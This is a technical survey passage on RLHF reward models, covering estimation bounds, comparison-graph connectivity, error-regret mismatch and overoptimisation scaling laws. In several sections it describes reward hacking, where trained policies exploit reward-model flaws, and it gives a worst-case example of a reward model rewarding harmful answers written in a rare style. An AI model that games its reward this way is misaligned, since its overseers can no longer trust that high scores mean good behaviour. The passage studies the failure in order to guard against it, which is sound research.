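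*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how to predict whether Ford's condition will hold before anyone collects labels. The test uses the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that weights each pair by its share of the comparisons times p(1 − p). (The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the preference probabilities.) If the second-smallest eigenvalue is at least 2 ln(m)/n for m items and n comparisons, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√m.

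For 100 equally good answers and evenly spread comparisons, the requirement is n ≥ 1,824. Comparing each of the 4,950 pairs once is therefore enough, with at most a 20% chance of failure. The true chance is far lower, because the most likely failure is that some answer wins or loses all 99 of its comparisons.

Chat data are much sparser. Fang and colleagues list Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as having about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers, so a typical answer appears once and either wins or loses. If each answer had its own free score, the fitted gap between the winner and loser of every pair would be infinite. Shared features don't always prevent this, because if some weighting of the features scores every winner above its loser, scaling up those weights always lowers the loss. A large neural network can often find such a weighting for its training pairs.

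Developers get a finite estimate by restricting the fit, and the restriction then largely determines the number. Take the pair that A won 100 times out of 100:

- If we cap the gap at 6, the estimate is 6.
- If we add a ridge penalty of half the squared gap to the total loss, the estimate is 3.4. A penalty one-tenth as large gives 5.2.
- If we stop training early, the estimate depends on when. Gradient descent on the average loss, starting from a gap of zero with steps of size 1, reaches 4.6 after 100 steps and 9.2 after 10,000.

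The ridge penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that rewards follow a normal distribution. Fang and colleagues also describe a prior that amounts to adding invented comparisons to the data. In the simplest version, adding one invented win for each answer would give a reward difference of ln 101, or about 4.6.

The 100 wins rule out a small gap, since a true gap of 1 would produce such a streak only about once in 40 trillion attempts, but they put no upper limit on the gap. Theorists often get an upper limit by assuming a known limit on the scores. Bong and Rinaldo criticise this assumption as unrealistic in many settings, because nobody knows the right limit beforehand.

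### An error bound for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues bound the error when the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), with d known features φ. For a language model, φ would typically be the output of the network with its last layer removed. They assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula with true weights θ*, that no feature vector is longer than L, and that θ* and the estimate θ̂ are no longer than B. (The weights must also sum to zero.)

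For comparison i, let zᵢ be the features of the first answer minus those of the second. The bound measures errors in a data-weighted norm, which for any vector v is

‖v‖²_D = (1/n) Σᵢ (v·zᵢ)² + λ|v|².

When v is the error θ̂ − θ*, the first term is the mean squared error in the reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. The second is a small regularisation term, with λ > 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

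‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. The proof compares the curvature of the loss around the true weights with the slope that randomness in the labels gives it there.

**Curvature.** The loss on one comparison with gap u has second derivative σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = 1/(2 + e^(−u) + e^u), which is the Fisher information again. A difference between two feature vectors can be as long as 2L, so no gap exceeds 2LB, and the second derivative never falls below

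γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2LB) + e^(2LB)).

(The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents, but its proof gives 2LB.) Write ℓ for the average loss, ∇ℓ for its gradient and Δ for θ̂ − θ*. Then

ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + ∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ + (γ/2)(1/n) Σᵢ (Δ·zᵢ)².

Since θ̂ minimises the loss, ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*), so the quadratic term is at most −∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most G‖Δ‖_D, where G is the length of the gradient in the norm dual to ‖·‖_D.

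**Gradient noise.** At the true weights, the gradient is an average of the vectors zᵢ, each multiplied by the difference between the label (1 or 0) and its true probability. These differences are independent, have mean zero and are at most 1 in absolute value, so each of the d directions adds at most 1/n to the expected value of G². By a concentration inequality, G² is below a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

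**Solving for the error.** Both weight vectors have length at most B, so |Δ| ≤ 2B. Adding the regularisation term to both sides gives

(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_D ≤ G‖Δ‖_D + 2γλB².

This is a quadratic inequality in ‖Δ‖_D, and its solution has the form of the bound.

### The cost of a wide reward range

γ is about 0.1 when LB = 1 and about 0.00005 when LB = 5. Because the bound contains γ², guaranteeing the same error takes about 5.3 million times as many comparisons when LB = 5 as when LB = 1.

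Much of that data requirement comes from the proof. For a single pair, the variance of the fitted gap is 1/(n p(1 − p)), which contains the curvature only once. Increasing the gap from 2 to 10 therefore multiplies the required comparisons by about 2,300. The proof gives a larger factor because it applies the lowest possible curvature to every pair and allows for full-sized noise even where the labels are nearly certain.

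Bong and Rinaldo avoid part of the problem when each item has its own score. Their bound depends on the score gaps between compared items, which can be much smaller than the full range of scores. Suppose eleven answers have rewards 0, 1, 2, ..., 10, and labellers compare only neighbours. Every comparison then has a gap of 1, and the factor in the bound that depends on the gap is about 5. If it were computed from the full range, it would be about 22,000.

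Even with a narrow range, the linear bound gives weak guarantees at realistic sizes. With 4,096 features (a common width for a mid-sized language model), 100,000 comparisons, LB = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound would be 1.9 if C were 1 and the λ term were negligible. The error in a gap can be at most 4. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 37 million comparisons. The result is more useful for showing how the error scales. Quadrupling the data halves the bound, and doubling the number of features doubles the data needed for the same bound.

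### Directions that nobody compared

A small error in the data-weighted norm doesn't mean that θ̂ is close to θ*. Suppose the reward has two features, politeness and length, and the two answers in every pair are equally long. Then length contributes nothing to v·zᵢ, so the first term of the norm doesn't depend on the length weight. The λ term does, but the λB² on the right-hand side of the bound allows an error in that weight proportional to B. So the theorem limits the length weight no more tightly than the assumed limit on the weights already does.

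Partial coverage is more common. Suppose 1% of pairs differ only in length, by one unit, and the other 99% have equal lengths. An error Δ in the length weight then adds 0.01Δ² to the squared norm. If the theorem guarantees a norm of at most 0.1, the length weight can still be off by 1, even though the fit would look excellent on the training pairs. The predicted reward gap between two answers that differ by five units of length can then be off by 5.

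When every answer has its own free score, this norm depends on the structure of the comparison graph. The features are then indicator vectors, and the first term becomes the average of (Δᵢ − Δⱼ)² over the compared pairs, where Δᵢ is the error in answer i's score. Its matrix is the graph Laplacian divided by the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues present their bound as a generalisation of a 2015 result by Nihar Shah and colleagues for this case. If the scores sum to zero, the squared error summed over all answers is at most the sum of (Δᵢ − Δⱼ)² over the compared pairs, divided by the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, known as its algebraic connectivity or Fiedler value.

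A connected graph is enough for identification, but some connected graphs require far more data than others for the same accuracy. Suppose 16 answers have equal true rewards and a developer collects 6,000 comparisons. The standard errors below are for the two answers farthest apart in the graph.

| Design | Comparisons per pair used | Algebraic connectivity | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
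| Every pair | 50 | 0.133 | 0.10 |
| Every answer against one fixed reference | 400 | 0.067 | 0.14 |
| A chain, each answer against the next | 400 | 0.0026 | 0.39 |

In the chain, the gap between the two ends is the sum of 15 separate estimates, so their errors accumulate. The chain would need 15 times as many comparisons to estimate that gap as accurately as the all-pairs design does.

### Margin and connectivity

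Chat datasets have a disconnected graph, so the algebraic connectivity is zero and the free-score bound is vacuous. Pukdee and colleagues therefore define a connectivity degree that applies to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. The connectivity degree, λ_conn, is the smallest value of a ratio over all pairs of candidate rewards f and g. The numerator is the mean squared difference between their gaps on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g among the answers to a prompt in the test distribution, averaged over prompts. If λ_conn is tiny, two rewards can nearly agree on the training comparisons and disagree widely at test time.

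For free scores, this is equivalent to the algebraic connectivity. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. If the true reward is among the candidates and the candidates are bounded, the mean squared error in test gaps is at most a constant times

(1/λ_conn) × (complexity of the class + M√(ln(2/δ)/n)),

where M is another constant and the complexity term measures how easily the class can fit random labels. This generality has a price. In the linear theorem the squared error shrinks like 1/n, but here it shrinks like 1/√n at best, so halving the typical error in a gap can take 16 times the data instead of four.

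A learned reward orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the reward gap is smaller than the true gap, or margin. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs ordered correctly is therefore at least the share with a margin of k or more, minus the mean squared error in the gap divided by k². If 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the root mean squared error is 0.2, the reward orders at least 0.90 − 0.04/0.25 = 74% of pairs correctly. Halving the root mean squared error raises this bound to 86%.

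Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on synthetic data with 16 items and two-layer networks. When they spread the true rewards evenly without changing their order, accuracy rose, mostly in small samples and on the pairs whose rewards had been closest. They also varied how they drew the rejected answers. Connectivity and accuracy were both low when almost all the rejected answers were very bad or almost all were very good. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, which is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure. Choosing rejected answers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

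They then fitted four linear rewards on fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each using 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Another reward model labeled these test comparisons.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
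| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but does better than both safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and connectivity could explain this. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only four datasets, the margins come from the learned rewards, and PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. The UltraFeedback model also benefits from being trained on the kind of data used in the test.

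### Rates for neural reward models

The linear theorem assumes the features are given, whereas developers usually train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that depends on the reward function's curvature and doesn't vanish as n grows. They leave finding a bound that does vanish as an open problem.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) proves an error bound for networks trained on fixed features. It first contrasts reward-model datasets with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare language models. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model, while reward-model datasets typically have N/2 comparisons for N answers. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes on the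 order of N ln N comparisons. For the 320,000 answers in HH-RLHF, that is about 4 million comparisons, or 25 times as many as the dataset contains.

A shared reward function avoids this requirement because every comparison gives information about the same function. In the theorem, n counts comparisons, and no answer needs to appear twice. The assumptions are:

- The true reward is a smooth function of a known d-dimensional embedding (the numerical representation of a prompt and answer).
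- Choice probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1.
- The network is sparse, with bounded weights and a suitable size.
- Training comes close to the global minimum of the loss.

The error in the predicted choice probabilities, measured by a truncated KL divergence, then shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, at least as fast as

n^(−(1+a)s/((1+a)s + d)),

where s measures the smoothness of the reward and a larger a means fewer lopsided pairs.

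The bound shrinks much more slowly when the dimension d is large. With s = 2, a = 1 and d = 10, the exponent is −4/14, so halving the bound takes about 11 times the data. With d = 4,096, it takes 2^1025 times the data, a number with 309 digits. The theorem shows that sparse comparisons can work in principle, but it can't explain why reward models work with the data developers have. An explanation would need to assume more structure, for example that the reward depends on only a few directions in the embedding.

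Sun and colleagues also convert the error in probabilities into an error in reward gaps by dividing it by a quantity of the form p(1 − p), as in the one-pair formula. They conclude that labellers should compare answers with fairly similar rewards, since close pairs are better for measuring a gap. This is compatible with the finding that large margins help, because that finding concerns getting the order right.

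Their experiments favour training on pairs of answers that differ widely in quality. They generated ten answers per prompt and trained reward models either on the best and worst of the ten or on the two in the middle. The middle pairs often produced reward models that were of little use for picking good answers. Comparing answers to different prompts helped a great deal in that case, and it also helped when the pairs were random. Such comparisons can also determine how the reward's constants for different prompts relate, which same-prompt comparisons cannot. But the labellers were existing reward models with simulated noise, which can score any answer on one scale. People may find it hard to compare answers to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a good proof.

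### Is the right order enough?

If only the order matters, the reward model doesn't have to estimate the gaps between rewards accurately. Sun and colleagues argue that the learned reward only needs to be an increasing function of the true one, a property they call order consistency. For example, picking the best of several sampled answers gives the same result under any such function.

They offer a simpler training method on this basis. It trains an ordinary classifier on individual answers to predict whether each one won its comparison, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets, again with simulated labellers, the classifiers were generally better than Bradley-Terry models at selecting one answer from 500, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

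Their theoretical guarantee for order consistency requires much cleaner labels than these. With both of its tolerance parameters set to 0.05, the learned ordering must agree with 99.75% of the labels, and labellers must pick the better answer at least 97% of the time on all but a small share of pairs. The model is then guaranteed to order at least 75% of pairs correctly, minus that share. By the earlier rough estimate, InstructGPT's labellers picked the better answer only about 84% of the time.

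Order consistency is also too weak for the KL-penalised objective, which depends on both the ranking of responses and the sizes of the reward gaps between them. Estimating a gap takes far more comparisons when people nearly always agree on which response is better.

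## Why a well-fitted reward can still select a bad policy

The bounds so far limit a learned reward's average error over the compared pairs. The regret of a policy trained on that reward depends on the errors for the particular answers it produces. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, although a small error on every answer does.

### Small errors everywhere do little harm

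For a prompt x, let e(a) = r̂(x, a) − r*(x, a) − c(x) be the error in the learned reward on action a, apart from the free constant c(x). If |e(a)| ≤ ε for every action a, then the greedy policy's true reward on that prompt is at most 2ε below that of the best action.

To prove this, let a* be the action with the highest true reward and â the action with the highest learned reward. By the definition of e,

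r*(x, a*) − r*(x, â) = [r̂(x, a*) − r̂(x, â)] + e(â) − e(a*).

The bracket can't be positive, because â has the highest learned reward. The other two terms add up to at most 2ε. Averaging over prompts gives the same bound on the regret.

The loss can come close to 2ε. With ε = 0.1, two actions with true rewards of 1.00 and 0.81 can have learned rewards of 0.90 and 0.91. The greedy policy then picks the second action and loses 0.19 in true reward.

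Only two errors in the learned reward r̂ appear in the proof: how far it underrates the best action, and how far it overrates the action the policy takes. It can be badly wrong about every other action without harming the policy. But the policy takes whichever action r̂ scores highest, and an action can score highest because r̂ greatly overrates it.

### Four actions and one misleading label

Training controls only the average error on the data, so the error on a rarely compared action can be large.

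Zhu and colleagues show this with a counterexample that has one prompt, four actions and a linear reward. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every action, and its weight is there only to make the weights sum to zero.

| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward after a misleading label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
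| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Of the n comparisons in the dataset, n − 1 are between actions 1 and 2, and one is between actions 2 and 3. Actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives information only about θ₂. Actions 2 and 3 differ only in the first feature, so the single label for that pair is the only information about θ₁.

Action 3's true reward is 1 higher than action 2's, so the labeller prefers action 2 with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If the labeller does prefer action 2, the comparison loss contains the term −ln σ(θ₁), which keeps falling as θ₁ rises. The fit therefore raises θ₁ until the weight vector reaches its assumed maximum length of 2. For large n, the estimate of θ₂ is close to the correct 0.1, but the estimate of θ₁ is about 1.36 instead of −1. The last column of the table gives the resulting rewards.

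Any positive estimate of θ₁ makes the greedy policy pick action 1 or 2 and lose 1.0 or 1.1. Action 1 scores θ̂₁ + θ̂₂, which is more than action 4's θ̂₂, and action 2 scores θ̂₁, which is more than action 3's zero. The estimate is positive about 27% of the time, however large n is.

With n = 100,000, the learned reward has almost exactly the right gap for 99,999 of the comparisons, and its error in the data-weighted norm, the usual measure of fit, is typically only about 0.01. The estimation bound for linear rewards holds here, but it gives little information about θ₁.

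Zhu and colleagues state that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof covers only n above 500, because it uses a concentration bound to show that θ̂₂ is below 0.5 with probability at least 0.5. They multiply that probability by 0.26, their lower bound on the chance of a misleading label, and by a loss of 1, which gives an expected loss of at least 0.13.

The restriction does not matter. After a misleading label, θ̂₁ is positive unless action 1 wins nearly all its comparisons with action 2 (six out of six, for example), which makes θ̂₂ so large that the limit on the weights forces θ̂₁ down. The chance of such a lopsided result is at most about 2% for any n, so the expected loss is at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

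More data would help if they covered the right pair. With eleven labels on actions 2 and 3, a majority would favour the wrong action only about 5% of the time, whereas another million labels on actions 1 and 2 would change nothing. (Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic policy does well on the original data.)

### Picking the highest score picks overestimates

The counterexample depends on a neglected pair, but a milder problem arises even when the learned reward is equally accurate on every answer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 equally good answers, and each learned score equals the true reward plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, but the largest averages about 3.2, so the top score overstates that answer's true reward by about 3.2 on average. The average overstatement is about 1.5 with 10 answers and 4.9 with a million.

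A short argument explains why it grows so slowly. Let Z be the largest of N standard normal errors. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality gives e^(tE[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)]. The right-hand side is at most the sum of the N separate expectations, N e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives

E[Z] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2,

and t = √(2 ln N) makes the bound as small as possible, at √(2 ln N). For N = 1,000 this is 3.7, a little above the actual average.

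When all the answers are equally good, picking an overrated one costs nothing. It does cost something when true rewards vary too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the case where true rewards and errors are independent and normal. If both have mean zero, an answer with learned score s has an expected true reward of

s × Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(error)).

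If both variances are 1, the highest of 1,000 scores averages 4.6, and the answer with that score has an average true reward of 2.3. The best available answer has an average true reward of 3.2, so the regret is about 0.9. With a million answers, the average true reward of the selected answer rises to 3.4. Errors of this kind reduce the gain from selection, but selecting from more answers never lowers the average true reward of the chosen answer.

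The true reward falls only if the errors are worst among the highest scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, which a model produces with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare output and 0 for the other two, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. When the outputs are weighted by their probabilities, this reward has a correlation of 0.82 with true quality.

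Now use best-of-N sampling, with the learned reward picking the best of N outputs.

| N | Average learned reward | Average true quality | Share of the rare output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.537 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.573 | 0.734 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.627 | 0.466 | 87% |

As N grows, selection at first mostly replaces the 0.6 output with the 0.9 output. Once N is large enough for the rare output to turn up often, selection picks it every time it appears. In this later stage, which researchers call overoptimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

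An inaccurate reward doesn't always produce this curve. A constant offset, for example, does no systematic harm (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that the location of the errors matters by distorting a true reward in different regions. When the distorted reward reversed the order of the best answers, the policy looked acceptable under light optimisation, but its win rate collapsed under heavier optimisation. The win rate quickly approached the optimum even when the reward ranked only a small top group correctly, such as the best 10%.

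### Error-regret mismatch

The rare output was harmful because the learned reward happened to score it too high. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, study which datasets rule out such accidents. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a learned reward has low training error but its optimal policy has high regret.

The definition uses a data distribution D over state-action pairs, an error tolerance ε and a regret limit L. The error is the average absolute error of the learned reward under D, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret is scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. D is safe if every learned reward with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below L, whichever optimal policy for that reward the developer gets.

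Their first result is positive. If D gives every state-action pair some probability, then D is safe for a small enough ε. With one prompt, this follows from the proof of the 2ε bound. Let m be the smallest probability that D gives to any action. An average error of at most ε means that m × (|e(a*)| + |e(â)|) ≤ ε, so the regret is at most ε/m, and D is safe whenever ε < mL. For tasks with many steps, a sufficient condition is

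ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of J / range of r*) × m × L,

where J is now the discounted total reward. The authors show that this condition is tight up to a factor of √2.

The factor m makes the guarantee's condition hard to meet. If a prompt has 10,000 possible answers, all equally common in the data, and L = 0.1, the average error must stay below a hundred-thousandth of the reward range. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token answers, so the guarantee would require an accuracy that no training run could reach.

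A negative result covers the case where ε is fixed in advance. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and D gives a total probability below ε to the state-action pairs this policy visits. Then D is unsafe. The proof constructs a bad reward:

1. On the pairs that the bad policy visits, set the learned reward to the highest value of the true reward. Everywhere else, leave it equal to the true reward.
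2. The error is at most the full reward range and affects less than a share ε of the data, so the average error is below ε.
3. The bad policy now earns the highest possible reward at every step, which makes it optimal for the learned reward.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers in plain English, all with low rewards, but very few that replace every space with a cat emoji. A reward model could give high rewards to harmful answers in that style without noticeably increasing its training error.

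Adding the missing style to the data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them visit the same state-action pair, every data distribution is unsafe. The sets of state-action pairs they visit don't overlap, so the probabilities of these sets add up to at most 1, and at least one set has probability ε or less. For ε = 0.01, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer are enough to make every data distribution unsafe.

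Similar results hold when the policy is penalised for moving away from a reference policy. If D covers everything and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalised true objective, a small enough ε guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference. But for any fixed ε, D is unsafe if it gives a probability of at most ε/(1 + C) to the region of some deterministic worst-case policy. The constant C, which depends on the task, the penalty and L, makes this condition harder to meet because the false reward has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

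The paper proves a version for standard RLHF, with Bradley-Terry comparisons of answers from the reference model and a KL penalty. The data are unsafe if, for every prompt, some sufficiently bad answer is sufficiently unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁹, and the KL penalty has weight β = 1. If the learned reward scores this answer 25 points above all the others and scores those equally, the optimal penalised policy gives it with odds of 10⁻⁹ × e²⁵, or about 72 to 1. Only about two in a billion training pairs would contain the answer. Even if each added 25 to the total loss, the average loss would rise by only 0.00000005.

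Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. A dataset counts as unsafe if any bad reward function fits it, however unlikely training is to find that function. They note that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and they leave open how many real failures, such as jailbreaks, come from bad reward functions that fit the data. They consider the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

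They also derive an exact safety test for unpenalised optimisation, a set of linear inequalities that D must satisfy. The inequalities depend on the true reward, so nobody could apply the test to a real chatbot.

The four-action example is stronger in that the standard estimator fails with a known probability of about 27%, and the cause is ordinary label noise. But Zhu and colleagues chose the data distribution to produce that failure. Neither result shows how often reward models lead to bad policies in practice, and measuring that requires experiments.

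### Experiments with a known true reward

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive, because they have to judge the policy's answers at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

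They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted the gain in gold reward were

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

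Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the KL penalty weight. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

Using a larger reward model or more data delayed or reduced the damage from overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes through the same data were no better than one. A larger policy, with six billion parameters, gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more.

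Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two kinds of error. They attribute part of the shortfall in α to selecting for random noise, which slows progress without reversing it. They expect the eventual fall to come mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model can learn to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

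Zhu and colleagues cite this experiment as an empirical case of the failure they prove, but the match is only partial. The gold model's labels contained no random mistakes, so a misleading label like the one in the four-action example can't explain the fall, though it could result from poor coverage of the answers the policy reaches.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the fall can occur without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

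### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the learned reward models have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to up to 1,000 prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers, applied best-of-N selection for many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

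This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Across model sizes, optimisation methods, and clean or noisy labels, this formula explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak, while a straight line in M explained only about half. ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

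Their theory links this to the selection of maxima. Suppose the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and only a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and any other answer has an average reward as far as the data show. The policy can therefore do no better than take the best relevant answer among those 2M. The argument that bounded the largest of N errors then limits its gain over the starting policy to

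σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

With σ = p = 1, the limit is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by 38%. A separate limit of σ√(2K) applies if the policy's KL divergence from the reference is capped at K.

The theory assumes independent rewards, so a comparison gives no information about similar answers. This leaves out generalisation, which is most of what reward models are for, so it is surprising that the theory's formula fits networks that do generalise. The measured peaks are also optimistic for practical purposes, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best N. A developer sees only the learned reward, which doesn't show where the peak is.

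### Recent training runs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports this problem in the large-scale training of a reasoning model. Training against an in-house reward model for helpfulness led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward. The policy's reward score rose while its performance on complex reasoning tasks got worse.

The same pattern appears with rewards that don't come from pairwise preferences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied policies trained on rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. In a medical experiment, the true score on a benchmark unlike the training data peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training-style score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a science experiment, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

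*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a faster decline in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the average training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01 at step 45. These accuracy figures are uncertain because they come from so few questions, but a test on 320 questions after training leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that the original had got right, and corrected only 4 of the original's mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

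Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy can correct some of the reward model errors that the policy exploits. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the whole procedure several times, each time adding the new comparisons to the old ones and restarting the policy from the original model. The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed with each round, though later rounds brought smaller improvements.

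The obvious way to check whether a reward model is good enough before training a policy on it is to measure its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence in favour of this check. Reward models with the same held-out loss seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whether the loss was low because of model size or data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes newer, less encouraging results for reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer. These models consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them. Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain few of the answers that a heavily optimised policy will produce.

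## What coverage and pessimism can guarantee

A reward model can fit its comparisons well and still be wrong about the answers that a policy gives. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed dataset, addresses this problem using the ideas of coverage and pessimism. Coverage measures how much information the data contain about a particular policy. Pessimism steers the choice of policy away from those with poor coverage.

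### Measuring coverage

Take the linear reward again, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), and let zᵢ be the feature difference between the two answers in comparison i. The matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ + λI

is the covariance of these differences plus a small regularisation term. The data-weighted norm of an error Δ in the weights, which the estimation bound limits, is √(ΔᵀMΔ).

For a policy π, let u be the average of φ(x, π(x)) over prompts, minus a fixed reference vector v. The coverage coefficient of π is

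K(π) = √(uᵀM⁻¹u).

A small K(π) means that the data cover π well. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in π's average reward, measured relative to v, is at most K(π) times the data-weighted error in the weights.

In the earlier example where only 1% of pairs differ in length, a policy whose answers are five units longer than the reference's has K = 5/√0.01 = 50. If the other pairs each differ by one unit of politeness, a policy whose answers are one unit more polite has K ≈ 1.

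The definition averages the features before measuring them, so errors on different prompts can cancel. It therefore requires less than covering the best answer to each prompt separately.

### Covering one policy or all of them

The greedy policy π̂'s regret can only come from underrating the best policy π* or overrating π̂. If the data-weighted error is ρ, that regret is at most ρ × (K(π*) + K(π̂)). Since π̂ isn't known before the reward is fitted, a guarantee requires K to be small for every policy that might score highest.

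*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this all-policy coverage and contrasts it with single-policy coverage, which requires the data to cover only the policy one hopes to match. The difference is large in practice, because a dataset of decent answers may well cover a good policy, but no dataset covers every odd style in which a model could write a harmful answer.

### Why comparisons need a reference point

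Comparisons give information about differences in reward, so coverage must also be measured on differences. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two actions, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1) or its negative, so the data contain no information about the first weight. With v = 0, the coverage coefficient of either action grows without limit as λ approaches zero. But the first weight adds the same amount to both actions' rewards, so it does not affect the choice between them. Setting v = (1, 0) subtracts the shared first feature, and the coefficient of the first action is then at most 1.

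*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) subtracts each prompt's average reward over the data instead of a reference. It requires the mean squared error of this centred reward on the target policy's answers to be at most C times its mean squared error on the data. This condition holds if the target policy is at most C times as likely to give any answer as the process that generated the data. With linear rewards, it can hold even when the policy gives answers missing from the data, provided their features resemble those of answers in the data.

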